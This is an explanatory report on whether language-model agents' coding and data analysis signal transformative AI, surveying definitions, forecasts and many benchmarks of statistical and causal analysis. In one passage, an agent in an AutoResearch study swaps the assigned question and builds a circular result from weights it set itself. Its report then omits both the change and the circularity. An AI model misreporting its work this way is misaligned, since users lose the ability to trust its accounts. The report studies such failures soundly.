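# What language models' data analysis and coding show about transformative progress in the next few years

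## The claim and what it would take to justify it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing and code. They then train it further on instructions, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because computer code is text, a language model can write the code for a statistical analysis, and since about 2023 developers have been connecting models to software that runs the code and returns the output. A model connected this way can do much of what a quantitative researcher does at a computer, including planning a study, loading the data, fitting regressions and writing up the results.

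Some people conclude from this that such systems will transform research, or the whole economy, within a few years. Others reply that this conclusion is unjustified because the systems make too many errors and the tests are too unlike real work. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because people mean different things by "transform" and partly because the conclusion rests on several separate claims, each with its own evidence.

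### Two demonstrations

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), at MIT and Harvard, built an early and unusually complete example. Given a social situation, such as a bail hearing or a job interview, their system handles the rest of the study. Manning (2024) listed the steps in a talk: the model receives a topic, generates ideas, designs an experiment, runs it on other language models that play the subjects, collects and analyses the data, and repeats the process.

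The procedure is built around a structural causal model, a set of equations specifying which variables affect which. The simplest case is a single equation such as *Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + error*, where *Y* might be the final price in a negotiation and the *X*s the buyer's budget and the seller's attachment to the object. The equation determines in advance what to vary across the simulated subjects, what to measure and how to analyse it. The system estimates the *b*s from the simulated data. Across four situations, it found evidence for some of its own hypotheses but not for others.

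The Decoder's *Researchers unveil LLM-based system that designs and runs social experiments* reports that the researchers suggested their method could do for social science what AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did for its field. The article also notes that applying the results to real human behaviour remains a challenge. A simulated bail hearing, for example, yields data on how a language model plays a judge. These data are also not synthetic in the strict sense, which would mean that a program generated them from a process whose true answer is known, so the system's conclusions can't be checked against a known answer.

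A more recent case used real data. In Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*, a political scientist describes giving an AI coding assistant his own 2020 paper on voting by mail and asking it to replicate the paper and extend it to later elections. The assistant's work took under an hour and cost about ten dollars. He then had Graham Straus, a PhD student at UCLA, audit it. Straus collected the new data by hand, wrote his own code and read the assistant's code line by line. The assistant had correctly recorded when the policy took effect in 29 of 30 California counties, and its data correlated above 0.999 with Straus's. But it missed some races, skipped calculations for which it had the inputs, and documented its work poorly.

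The author infers from this a new kind of research institute, in which a few senior scholars each direct dozens and eventually hundreds of such systems. His answer to whether he has automated himself is "not yet, and maybe not ever in the ways that matter most". Others have made the same inference from less evidence. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found himself debating statistical methods with a system that had built its own research environment. Mollick took this as a sign that digital co-workers were replacing chatbots.

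### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model that only answers in text can still help with data analysis, but a person has to run the code. Cohen, in *Claude the scientist(?)*, chose to work this way so that he would stay involved. He used Claude in a browser, ran the code it wrote on his own machine and reported the results back. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts on what they return, so it doesn't need a person to run the code. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the output or error message to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, writes that a social scientist can now run an analysis in the statistical language R without knowing the language, as long as R is installed.

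The loop is good at removing errors that crash the code, because a crash produces a message and the agent can try again. A silent error, where the code runs without warning but gives a wrong result, produces no such message. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for interesting patterns in a behavioural dataset of 100 people. It tested every pairwise correlation, along with group comparisons, and reported the strongest significant finding, that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities (p-value 0.019). A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if no real relationship exists, and a low one is weaker evidence when it is picked from many tests. Even ten variables make 45 pairs, and if none were related and the tests were independent, at least one pair would have a p-value as low as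 0.019 about 58% of the time. The code worked, but its output doesn't establish whether the finding is real.

A harness (some writers say "scaffold") is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model's scores depend partly on its harness. In her forecasts for 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, required that a model play video games with only a generic harness. Her *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a project that used a harness highly optimised for one card game. Its agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up. A success rate achieved with a specialised harness may therefore reveal little about what the same model does in an ordinary office.

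A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A system's success rate is the share of tasks it gets right under that rule, and its error rate is the remainder. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, as Lee (2026) shows in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Once the leading models all score close to such a ceiling, differences between them could be noise, and researchers call the benchmark saturated.

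Lee also points to a limitation of benchmarks that harder questions do not remove. Most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and automatically, for example by running tests on code. Much work consists of judgment tasks, such as choosing a research question, which only an expert can assess or whose quality becomes clear only with time. In workplaces, the goal may change partway through, the task depends on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well.

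### Two meanings of "transformative"

The economic sense goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who set it out for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016. Transformative AI, in Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which suffices:

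- AI able to perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

One of his illustrations, which is close to the demonstrations above, describes systems that analyse the literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them. The systems in his illustration meet the definition because they speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so designing an experiment isn't enough by itself.

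Readers often think the definition sets a lower bar than it does. Open Philanthropy reported in a later post that most people who encounter it misunderstand it, perhaps partly because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution." In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clear this up by distinguishing three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, but they differ in how broad and extreme it is. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI changes the basic measures of human progress, as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky's term corresponds to their top level, so a forecast of "transformative AI" can mean change on the scale of electricity or of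 the Industrial Revolution, depending on whose terms the forecaster uses. In this report, the economic sense always means the latter.

The narrower sense concerns AI research alone. It means a lasting acceleration of 2x or more, so that the field makes at least as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. This threshold is no longer remote. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic now moves at about twice its historical pace, though not all of the speed-up comes from AI.

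Doubling the pace of progress is a much stronger claim than doubling the output of the staff. Suppose that human work takes half of a research cycle and waiting for experiments to run takes the other half. If AI makes the human work four times as fast, the whole cycle runs 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6, times as fast. Even if AI makes the human work instantaneous, the cycle only doubles in speed.

### Five steps from a demonstration to a transformation

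Somebody who goes from the voting study to a transformed economy has made at least five claims:

1. The system succeeds in tests.
2. It succeeds reliably in real work.
3. The work is worth more than the cost of checking it.
4. The gains continue at the present rate.
5. The gains add up to transformation, in one of the two senses.

A person who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is only an illustration, since each claim can be partly true, but it shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

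Success in tests is the easiest to establish. Tests on synthetic data measure it directly because the experimenter knows the true answer. Benchmarks of data analysis and coding also measure it directly, to the extent that their scoring rules are sound.

Judging reliability in real work requires other evidence, from trials in which agents carry out open-ended research, field studies of people at their jobs, and the AI laboratories' own records. An 80% success rate could mean that a system always fails the same fifth of the tasks, which users can learn to avoid, or that it fails every task one time in five. The second is a problem of repeatability, which is whether the same system gives a correct answer each time it is given the same task. Small error rates also accumulate, so an analysis with ten independent operations, each right 98% of the time, is entirely correct only about 82% of the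 time. A single omission can also ruin a study. AI Digest's *Research Robots* describes a trial in which agents using 2025 models designed an experiment on human subjects and recruited 39 participants over two weeks, but left out the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare.

The cost of checking decides whether a cheap result is also a useful one. The author of the voting study reckons that a skilled graduate student would need two days for the extension, or $1,040 at $65 an hour, against about $10 for the agent. If a person has to redo a share *r* of the agent's results, the agent saves money only when

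10 + cost of check + *r* × 1,040 < 1,040.

If one result in five has to be redone, the agent still saves money as long as the check costs less than $822, or about twelve and a half hours of the student's time. That is a generous allowance, but Straus's audit amounted to doing the whole job again, in which case the agent saves nothing. The formula also leaves out the harm from errors that the check misses. The balance gets worse as output grows. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that an agent can now rerun a paper's analysis under every reasonable alternative choice with little effort, while human reviewers have no more patience than before. Field studies bear on this step if they count the time people spend on review. For verifiable tasks, the cost of checking can be close to zero, which is one reason coding has advanced first.

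Judging whether the gains will continue requires trend lines, above all METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Small disagreements about the growth rate produce very different forecasts. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every year grows eightfold.

Which evidence is relevant to the last step depends on the sense of "transformative". The laboratories' records are relevant to the narrower sense, and economic models, adoption data and expert forecasts to the economic sense. Faster analysis may run into limits elsewhere. One limit, noted in the voting study, is that no amount of computation creates new natural experiments, the accidents of policy and timing from which social scientists learn about cause and effect.

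If agents speed up AI research itself, the resulting models may be more reliable and progress may quicken, so success in the narrower sense would strengthen several of the other claims in the chain at once. Much of the case for short timelines depends on this feedback loop.

### The main positions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects by extrapolation that the loop will close soon. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all judged it likely that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring a system for which a company would give up its entire human research staff.

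Cotra takes trends seriously but is more cautious about them. In August 2026 she found that AI was reaching her milestones about 30–50% faster than she had predicted in January, but she declined to automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. Her colleagues' estimates vary widely. When a reporter asked METR's researchers earlier in 2026 how likely it was that AI would begin rapidly improving itself that year, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%, according to The Indian Express.

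The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark, and that internal records from OpenAI and Google show agents succeeding reliably only on far shorter tasks than the charts imply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made the more basic objection that language models remain unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data, however well they score.

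Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity. They think its economic effects will take decades, even if the models themselves improve rapidly, because firms, professions and regulators have to reorganise around a technology before it changes much.

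## Tests on synthetic data, where the right answer is known

In a test on synthetic data, the experimenter writes the program that generates the data, so the program's settings serve as the answer key. A full test goes as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a data-generating process, meaning a set of equations with random noise that produces every value in the dataset.
2. They plant an effect in it, for example by making a treatment raise the outcome by a fixed amount.
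3. The model under test, which sees neither the equations nor the effect, designs a study. It decides what to vary, what to measure and how many people to include.
4. A simulator runs that design and returns the data.
5. The model analyses the data and reports an estimate, ideally with a margin of error.
6. A scoring program compares the estimate with the planted effect.

Many tests leave out the third step and hand the model a finished dataset.

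In a hypothetical trial with 200 people in each arm, the treatment raises the outcome by 0.30 standard deviations. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate, is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10. An estimate counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.196 here. The estimates scatter around 0.30, so about 85% of them are significant, and this share is the trial's power. Even correct code therefore misses the effect in about 15% of simulated trials, and a tester who marked every miss as a mistake would wrongly fail it each time. It's better to run many trials, or to score how far each estimate is from the truth.

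A common planning rule for 80% power is *n* = 16σ²/δ² people per arm, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For this trial that is 16/0.09, or about 178 people per arm, so 200 are enough.

### Finding a planted effect in given data

In July 2023 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users Code Interpreter, a tool that runs the Python code a model writes, and people posted the charts and regressions it produced from their files. Readers could see that the code ran, but without known answers they couldn't tell how often the results were right. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan et al., 2024) tested a more ambitious system, data-to-paper, which takes a dataset from a person, proposes hypotheses, writes and debugs the code, runs the tests and writes a paper. The four case studies used public datasets;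 two had an open goal and two had a fixed one. On simple goals, about 80–90% of the papers were free of major errors. On harder goals, the system needed a person to steer it. Because the data were real, the right answers weren't known, and published analyses had to serve as the standard instead.

*DiscoveryBench* (2024) combines 903 synthetic tasks in 48 domains with 264 tasks from published papers. In each task, the agent gets a dataset and a goal and has to find a relationship between variables in some context. One of the real tasks, which *AstaBench* (2025) reproduces, is to find how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia. Language models generated the synthetic tasks, so those tasks contain only the pitfalls that a language model happened to include.

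*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) goes further by including questions that the available data cannot answer. Each scene consists of a short story and a table of data from a hidden structural causal model. In one, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and an unmeasured property of the subsoil affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose. Comparing irrigated with unirrigated fields therefore mixes the effect of the water with the effect of the subsoil. In some scenes, no analysis of the data can separate such effects, and the correct response is to decline to answer.

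GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship and the best current model, passed 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks on an exam modelled on real studies, and passed 94% of them all three times it tried. None of the other eleven agents averaged above 82%. Astra also passed 90% on a harder exam. But models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. They were also overconfident, as their 95% confidence intervals contained the truth less than 95% of the time. Three quarters of the misses occurred because the intervals were too narrow rather than off-centre. Astra came only fourth overall on the harder exam because of this overconfidence.

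Leban and colleagues also tested repeatability by giving three models the same 45 tasks ten times each. Astra's pass rate was almost the same whether they counted its best attempts or required every attempt to be right. The other two, the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6, nearly matched Astra on their best attempts but fell far behind when every attempt had to be right. A single run would have made them look much more reliable than they are. Even Astra was inconsistent on numerical estimates, where the errors in its worst attempts were about ten times as large as in its best.

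In the simplest test, the right answer is that there is no relationship. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, shuffled every column of a dataset independently, which destroys all relationships in it, and asked an agent the original research question. The agent, which ran on the now several-generations-old GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Its answers rose as they should when the researchers planted increasingly strong signal. But on the shuffled data it sometimes reported a strong relationship, either because it misread a significance test or because it tried several tests and kept the one with the lowest p-value, much as in Kucharski's example. As a measure of confidence, a second agent reviewed each analysis and guessed how often a rerun would come out more positive, but on shuffled data the correlation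 between its guesses and the actual frequency was only 0.18.

### Choosing the experiments

*BoxingGym* (2025) is an early benchmark that, unlike the tests above, lets the agent decide what data to collect. The agent picks an experimental design, and a simulator draws the outcome from a distribution that depends on the design and a hidden parameter. In a psychology task, for instance, the parameter describes how a participant behaves, the design is the question the agent asks and the outcome is the reply. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) hides the force law of a simulated world. *CausaLab* (2026) hides a causal model and draws a new one for every episode, so an agent can't score by remembering textbook examples.

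*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on experimental design. The agent starts with an outcome *Y* and a set of possible causes, whose names are random strings. It has a budget for observations and experiments, and experiments use more of it. In an experiment, the agent sets chosen variables to chosen values in two random groups. At the end it must name the variables that affect *Y* directly and estimate each effect. This is hard because indirect causes also change *Y*. If *A* affects *B* and *B* affects *Y*, then changing *A* changes *Y*, so the agent can rule out a direct effect of *A* only with a controlled experiment that holds *B* fixed while varying *A*.

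Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, could interpret data from controlled experiments but rarely ran such experiments itself. Given controlled data, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 of 15 when the experiments let the other variables vary. When Liu and colleagues showed it the full causal diagram and asked only for the sizes of the effects, it ran no controlled experiment in any of 15 attempts. Raising the budget 125-fold lifted exact answers from 17% to 78%. The agent tested more candidates but no more carefully, and even at the top budget only 15% of episodes contained a controlled experiment.

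Across 3,779 episodes, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to experimental design and almost none to interpretation. I put less weight on that figure than on the 14 out of 15.

The scoring counts each error only at the earliest step that failed, so an agent that never tests a variable doesn't also lose marks for misreading the evidence about it.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without prompting and named exactly the right causes every time on its set of tasks. Two other models also ran them unprompted but were exactly right only 60% and 53% of the time. Three more models ran controlled experiments once they were given a written five-step procedure, and they scored 87%, 73% and 40%. Limiting how much data an agent could collect at once raised exact answers from 21% to 64%. The best limit was 7 samples, very close to the 6.6 given by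 the power calculation, which suggests that the agent wasn't working out the sample size itself. A textbook procedure of screening the variables, running one controlled experiment on each and applying a corrected t-test was exactly right in 299 of 300 trials at the standard budget. Astra's perfect score therefore means that it now matches a script a competent statistician could write for this problem.

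*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder search problem. The output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has dropped, and the agent can run 15 experiments with about 25 controls to find a fix and explain the cause. The names are realistic, but the program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowledge of greenhouses doesn't help. Astra gave both a working fix and a correct explanation in 43% of the simulated worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. In worlds with two independent causes, no model fixed more than 6%. Results also varied widely between runs, with Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds.

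A short script fixed about 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra because the script keeps all its data in memory, while Astra sees only its latest result and its own notes. When Astra could see the full history, its rate of complete success rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. The script also can't explain the cause well. Still, anyone who cites an agent's success in a simulated world as a sign of transformative ability should first check how well a simple script does there.

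The same researchers gave models simpler tasks in which the question states which effect to estimate. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the basic questions right under at least one harness. Current models are much better at answering a well-posed question about data than at working out which question to ask.

### When the data break the assumptions

Suppose that in the trial with 200 people per arm, the lowest-scoring 20% of the control arm drops out before the final measurement. If the scores follow a normal distribution, losing the lowest fifth raises the control arm's mean by 0.28/0.80, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The code that correctly found an effect of 0.30 would now report 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.13, which excludes the true effect. The code is still correct and the method still suits the trial the experimenter described, but because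 of the dropout, the data no longer match that description.

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) calls this kind of error "method-data mismatch". The arithmetic is right, but the result isn't a valid answer to the causal question because the data don't meet the method's requirements. The paper argues that AI makes the error more common and harder to see. The error used to require someone skilled enough to implement a method but not skilled enough to check its assumptions, whereas an AI assistant will now run the method on whatever data it gets.

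A simulation without dropout can show that an agent writes correct code and picks a suitable method for a stated process, but not whether it would notice that the control arm has 160 people instead of 200 and ask where the others went. An analyst who noticed couldn't recover the 0.30 from the data alone, but could report a range. One standard approach removes 20% of the treated arm to match the control arm's loss, first the lowest outcomes and then the highest, and repeats the comparison each time. This gives a range from −0.40 to 0.30, and which end is closer to the truth depends on who left.

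An experimenter can simulate dropout too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that language models make this easier, because a researcher can describe in words how the data should violate the plan's assumptions, then check whether the analysis still works. Several benchmarks include planted flaws of this sort.

The drone game in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the dropout example. The agent decides how to armour a drone's components, but sees damage records only for drones that came back. In one scenario, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the drones that return tend to have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna looks sensible, but it means fewer drones survive. The agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submits a final design. The best of 30 models, Claude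 Opus 4.5 from 2025, had 68% of its final fleet survive, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. Newer models may well do better. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the written report, so many of the good designs probably came from trial and error.

ACED has some evidence on newer models. In worlds where a hidden filter distorts the records, Opus 5.5 found a working fix 58% of the time, Astra 56% and Sol 50%. But an agent there can avoid the problem by running its own experiments, which the filter doesn't affect. In the dropout example, rerunning the experiment wouldn't help, because people would drop out again.

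Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a blind test with flaws planted in prediction models rather than datasets. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies, using three kinds of flaw. One kind made the model underestimate the risk for a subgroup of patients, and another reversed the effect of a known risk factor. Astra could only query each model for predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script that the researchers wrote to detect those three kinds of flaw found all 24.

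That is strong evidence that a current model can find a flaw nobody has described to it. But the prompt asked for a list of problems, which is more of a hint than the owner of a dataset with unexplained dropout would usually give. Astra's audits also produced 1,089 reports that the researchers could check by program, or about eleven per audit, and 60% of them failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to matter, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Sorting through these reports adds to the work of checking.

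Planting flaws therefore answers much of the objection, but designers can only plant flaws they have thought of. If an agent catches dropout, survivorship and confounding in tests, that is some reason to trust it on those three. Real datasets also contain mistakes that nobody thought to test for, such as a job title that changed its meaning when two companies merged.

### When the same model writes the simulation and analyses it

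In all of these benchmarks, the agent can't see the process that generates the data. An agent working alone on a research question often writes that process itself, as a simulation, then analyses the output and reports what it found. If it doesn't think of participants dropping out, it will leave dropout out of both the simulation and the analysis, so the two will agree just as well as if it had included dropout in both. The agreement shows that the code does what the agent intended, which is useful for catching bugs or planning a sample size, but it isn't evidence about the world.

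*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 whose task called for a measure of prediction error. The agent instead modeled what keeps small and medium-sized firms from adopting a technology, and concluded that a lack of skills was the most important barrier. It had set the weight of each barrier by hand, so the top-ranked barrier was simply the one it had given the most weight. It then tested the result by varying those same weights by up to 40% in either direction, and skills still came first in 68% of the runs. The agent's report listed five limitations but mentioned neither the circularity nor the change of question.

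The study by Manning and colleagues is less circular, because its data came from other language models. It is still partly circular, since models trained on much the same text supplied both the hypotheses and the behaviour used to test them.

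## Benchmarks of realistic data analysis

Most tests on synthetic data give the agent one tidy table with clearly labelled columns. Analysts in companies and government rarely start with such a table. To tell a sales manager which of last quarter's leads deserve a follow-up call, an analyst has to find the leads in one system, match them to call transcripts in another, work out from each transcript what the customer wanted, and know what makes a lead worth pursuing. In 2026 several research teams published benchmarks based on this kind of work. On four of them, the best agents scored between 48% and 69%, far below what many models score on clean data with a well-posed question.

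### What a clean table leaves out

Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, began by interviewing six companies that were building data-analysis agents. Four difficulties kept coming up:

- The data for one question sits in several databases, which use different query languages.
- The databases label the same thing differently. An analyst matches rows in two tables through a shared identifier, called a join key, and here the keys don't match.
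- Some of the values are in free text, so the analyst has to extract them before counting or filtering anything.
- The question assumes knowledge of the field, for example that analysts calculate a share's volatility from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

Company data is private, so Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark by deliberately damaging public datasets. In one, they changed a book's identifier from bid_123 in the first database to bref_123 in the second. They also had a language model add the publication date to the book descriptions, then deleted the date column. In data on US government contracts, they wrote the amounts in many ways, including 1500000, 1.5M, "one million five hundred thousand dollars" and $1,050,000 + $450,000. Separately in each table, they also swapped characters in the contract numbers as a bad scan would, such as the letter O for a zero.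 The benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets. Every question needs at least two databases, 73% involve identifiers that don't match across databases, and 84% require extracting values from text.

Long documentation is a separate obstacle. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 505 questions about 17 US national surveys, with answers taken from official publications that used the surveys. The agent gets the raw data and the manuals but not the publications. The manuals for a survey average 263,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or very roughly 200,000 words. The agent has to search them for the names of the right variables, the definition of the population and the survey weights, which correct for some groups being more likely to be in the sample than others. An agent that overlooks the weights will still get a number, but it will describe the sample rather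 than the country.

Requests also change as an analysis goes on. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 long sessions, with 2,225 requests in total, built from notebooks on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. One 36-turn session is a search for promising Netflix markets. At turn 18 the user changes the cutoff for a long film, for that question only. At turn 24 the user asks for the current top markets with their scores from turn 12, which predate a penalty for markets that depend on a few directors. The agent therefore has to know which version of each definition applies. On average, a request depends on something from about 11 turns earlier.

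Two other benchmarks cover the more routine parts of the job. *DataGovBench* (2025) has 150 tasks in cleaning and combining data, such as filling in missing values and removing duplicates. Of these, 100 involve a single operation and 50 several linked ones. Its designers generated noisy data to go with a known correct version, so a script can score the result. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has 102 tasks from the financial technology company Ant Group and 242 generated ones. On average, a task comes with 6.4 files and almost half a gigabyte of data, and its reference solution is 114 lines long.

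### The scores, and what counts as a correct answer

| Benchmark | Year | Size | Models tested | Best score | How answers were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues | 2026 | 104 questions | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | A script looks for the known answer in the reply |
| LongDS, Xu and colleagues | 2026 | 68 sessions, 2,225 requests | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | A language model compares the reply with a reference answer |
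| LongDA, Li and colleagues | 2026 | 505 questions | GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and other models from 2025 | 69.16% (GPT-5) | The number must be within 5% of the published one, or within 1 if that is larger |
| AgenticDataBench, Sun and colleagues | 2026 | 344 tasks | Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.8% (Kimi K2.5) | Scripts give each result a score from 0 to 1 |

None of these four evaluations includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which are among the strongest models of late 2026. This is a serious gap, because Astra scored well above every other agent on the right-or-wrong tasks in Leban and colleagues' exam. Newer results may appear first on the Data Agent Benchmark, which accepts outside submissions and had received 29 when Ma and colleagues wrote their paper. For now, the table shows what agents could do with models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, some of which were mid-range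 even then.

The rows aren't comparable. The oldest model, GPT-5, has the highest score, partly because the scoring rules differ so much. The Data Agent Benchmark's script checks whether the reply contains the complete right answer and ignores any errors that come with it. If the answer is a list of 15 books, an agent that names those 15 and ten others still passes. Li and colleagues' rule allows a relatively wide margin for small numbers. When the published figure is 8%, any answer from 7% to 9% counts as correct. AgenticDataBench gives partial credit, so its 48.8% is an average mark, not the share of tasks the agent got entirely right.

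Xu and colleagues grade more strictly, marking the response to each request either right or wrong. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also one of the models tested, but it came last, and its grades matched those of humans 93% of the time in a blind audit.

Results from three other benchmarks are similar or worse. *DSAgentBench* requires agents to carry out a whole workflow in a real computer environment. The best of 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7% of the tasks, while every open-source agent stayed below 1%. The agents often failed at operating the computer and coordinating its tools, so the scores don't measure data analysis alone. In *DAComp*, a benchmark of 210 tasks from December 2025, success rates were below 20% on data engineering (turning raw sources into tables ready for analysis), and scores on the analysis itself averaged below 40%. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues,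 2026) includes 57 analysis tasks in which the agent has to clean the data first. Most of the 2025 models tested did worse on these than on web search or general tool use.

### How a wrong answer comes about

In one question, Ma and colleagues ask which decade of publication has the highest average book rating, counting only decades with at least ten rated books. The book records are in one database and the readers' ratings in another. The correct answer is the 2020s.

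In one failed attempt, the agent fetched the ratings, calculated an average for each book and merged the results with the book records. It then grouped the books by decade, averaged their averages and returned the decade with the highest result. The code ran without an error, but the answer was wrong because the agent should have averaged all the individual ratings in each decade.

The difference can be large. Suppose a decade has two books, one with a single five-star rating and one with 99 ratings that average 4.0. The average of the two books is 4.5, but the average of the 100 ratings is 4.01. A decade of obscure books with one enthusiastic reader each can therefore rank above a decade of widely read ones. A manager who saw only the final answer would have no reason to doubt it, since any decade is plausible.

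Another attempt at the same question went wrong earlier, when the agent extracted each book's publication year from a sentence. It searched the text for any four digits starting with 19 or 20 and kept the smallest match. One book came out in 2004, but its ISBN contains the digits 1932, so the agent assigned it to the 1930s.

Ma and colleagues classify the first attempt as a wrong plan, because it would have failed even if executed perfectly, and the second as a wrong implementation of a sound plan. The first classification is debatable, because many people would read "average rating" as the average over books. Two of the researchers solved every question independently and reworded the ones that seemed ambiguous, but this one is arguably still ambiguous. An analyst in an office could have asked which meaning was intended.

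### Wrong plans, wrong code and silent errors

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 label the kind of failure in 196 unsuccessful attempts by the three agents. It attributed 57% to a wrong implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to using the wrong data. GPT-5.4 attributed 44% of the same attempts to a wrong implementation and 42% to a wrong plan. One of the researchers reviewed 30 attempts and fully agreed with GPT-5's labels on 20. The split between wrong plans and wrong implementations is therefore uncertain. There is better evidence that agents usually find the right tables and columns, since both models and the human reviewer found wrong data less common than the other two failures.

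*Evals for Data Agents*, hamel.dev's summary of a talk by Shankar, reports that the agents often wrote a plan at the start and stuck to it even after the data had contradicted it. This may explain why running code protects them less than one might expect. Running code produces plenty of evidence that a plan is wrong, such as a merge that loses half the rows, but unlike a crash, this evidence doesn't force the agent to revise the plan.

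The agents were particularly weak at text extraction. They nearly always used regular expressions, which are patterns that match sequences of characters. Date formats vary in the patent data, from "dated 5th March 2019" to "March the 18th, 2019", and no pattern that the agents wrote covered every variant. All three agents failed every patent question in every run. In a cancer dataset, a search for MALE also matched the last four letters of FEMALE, so the agent recorded the wrong sex for some patients.

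It's odd that language models fail in this way, since they can easily read a date in a sentence. Instead of writing a pattern, they could have read the records themselves or passed them to another model. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ever passed records to another model, and only on one dataset of news articles. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made extraction tools. If that works, this weakness could disappear quickly even if the underlying models don't improve.

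Most of these failures are silent errors, and many happen while the agent is preparing the data, before it runs any statistics. In another failed attempt, the agent fetched only the first 200 reviews and the first 500 books, although the question included no such limit. Programmers often do this to get a quick look at a large table, but the agent used the truncated tables for its final answer. In yet another, the agent had to list books with a perfect average rating and forgot to filter for that rating.

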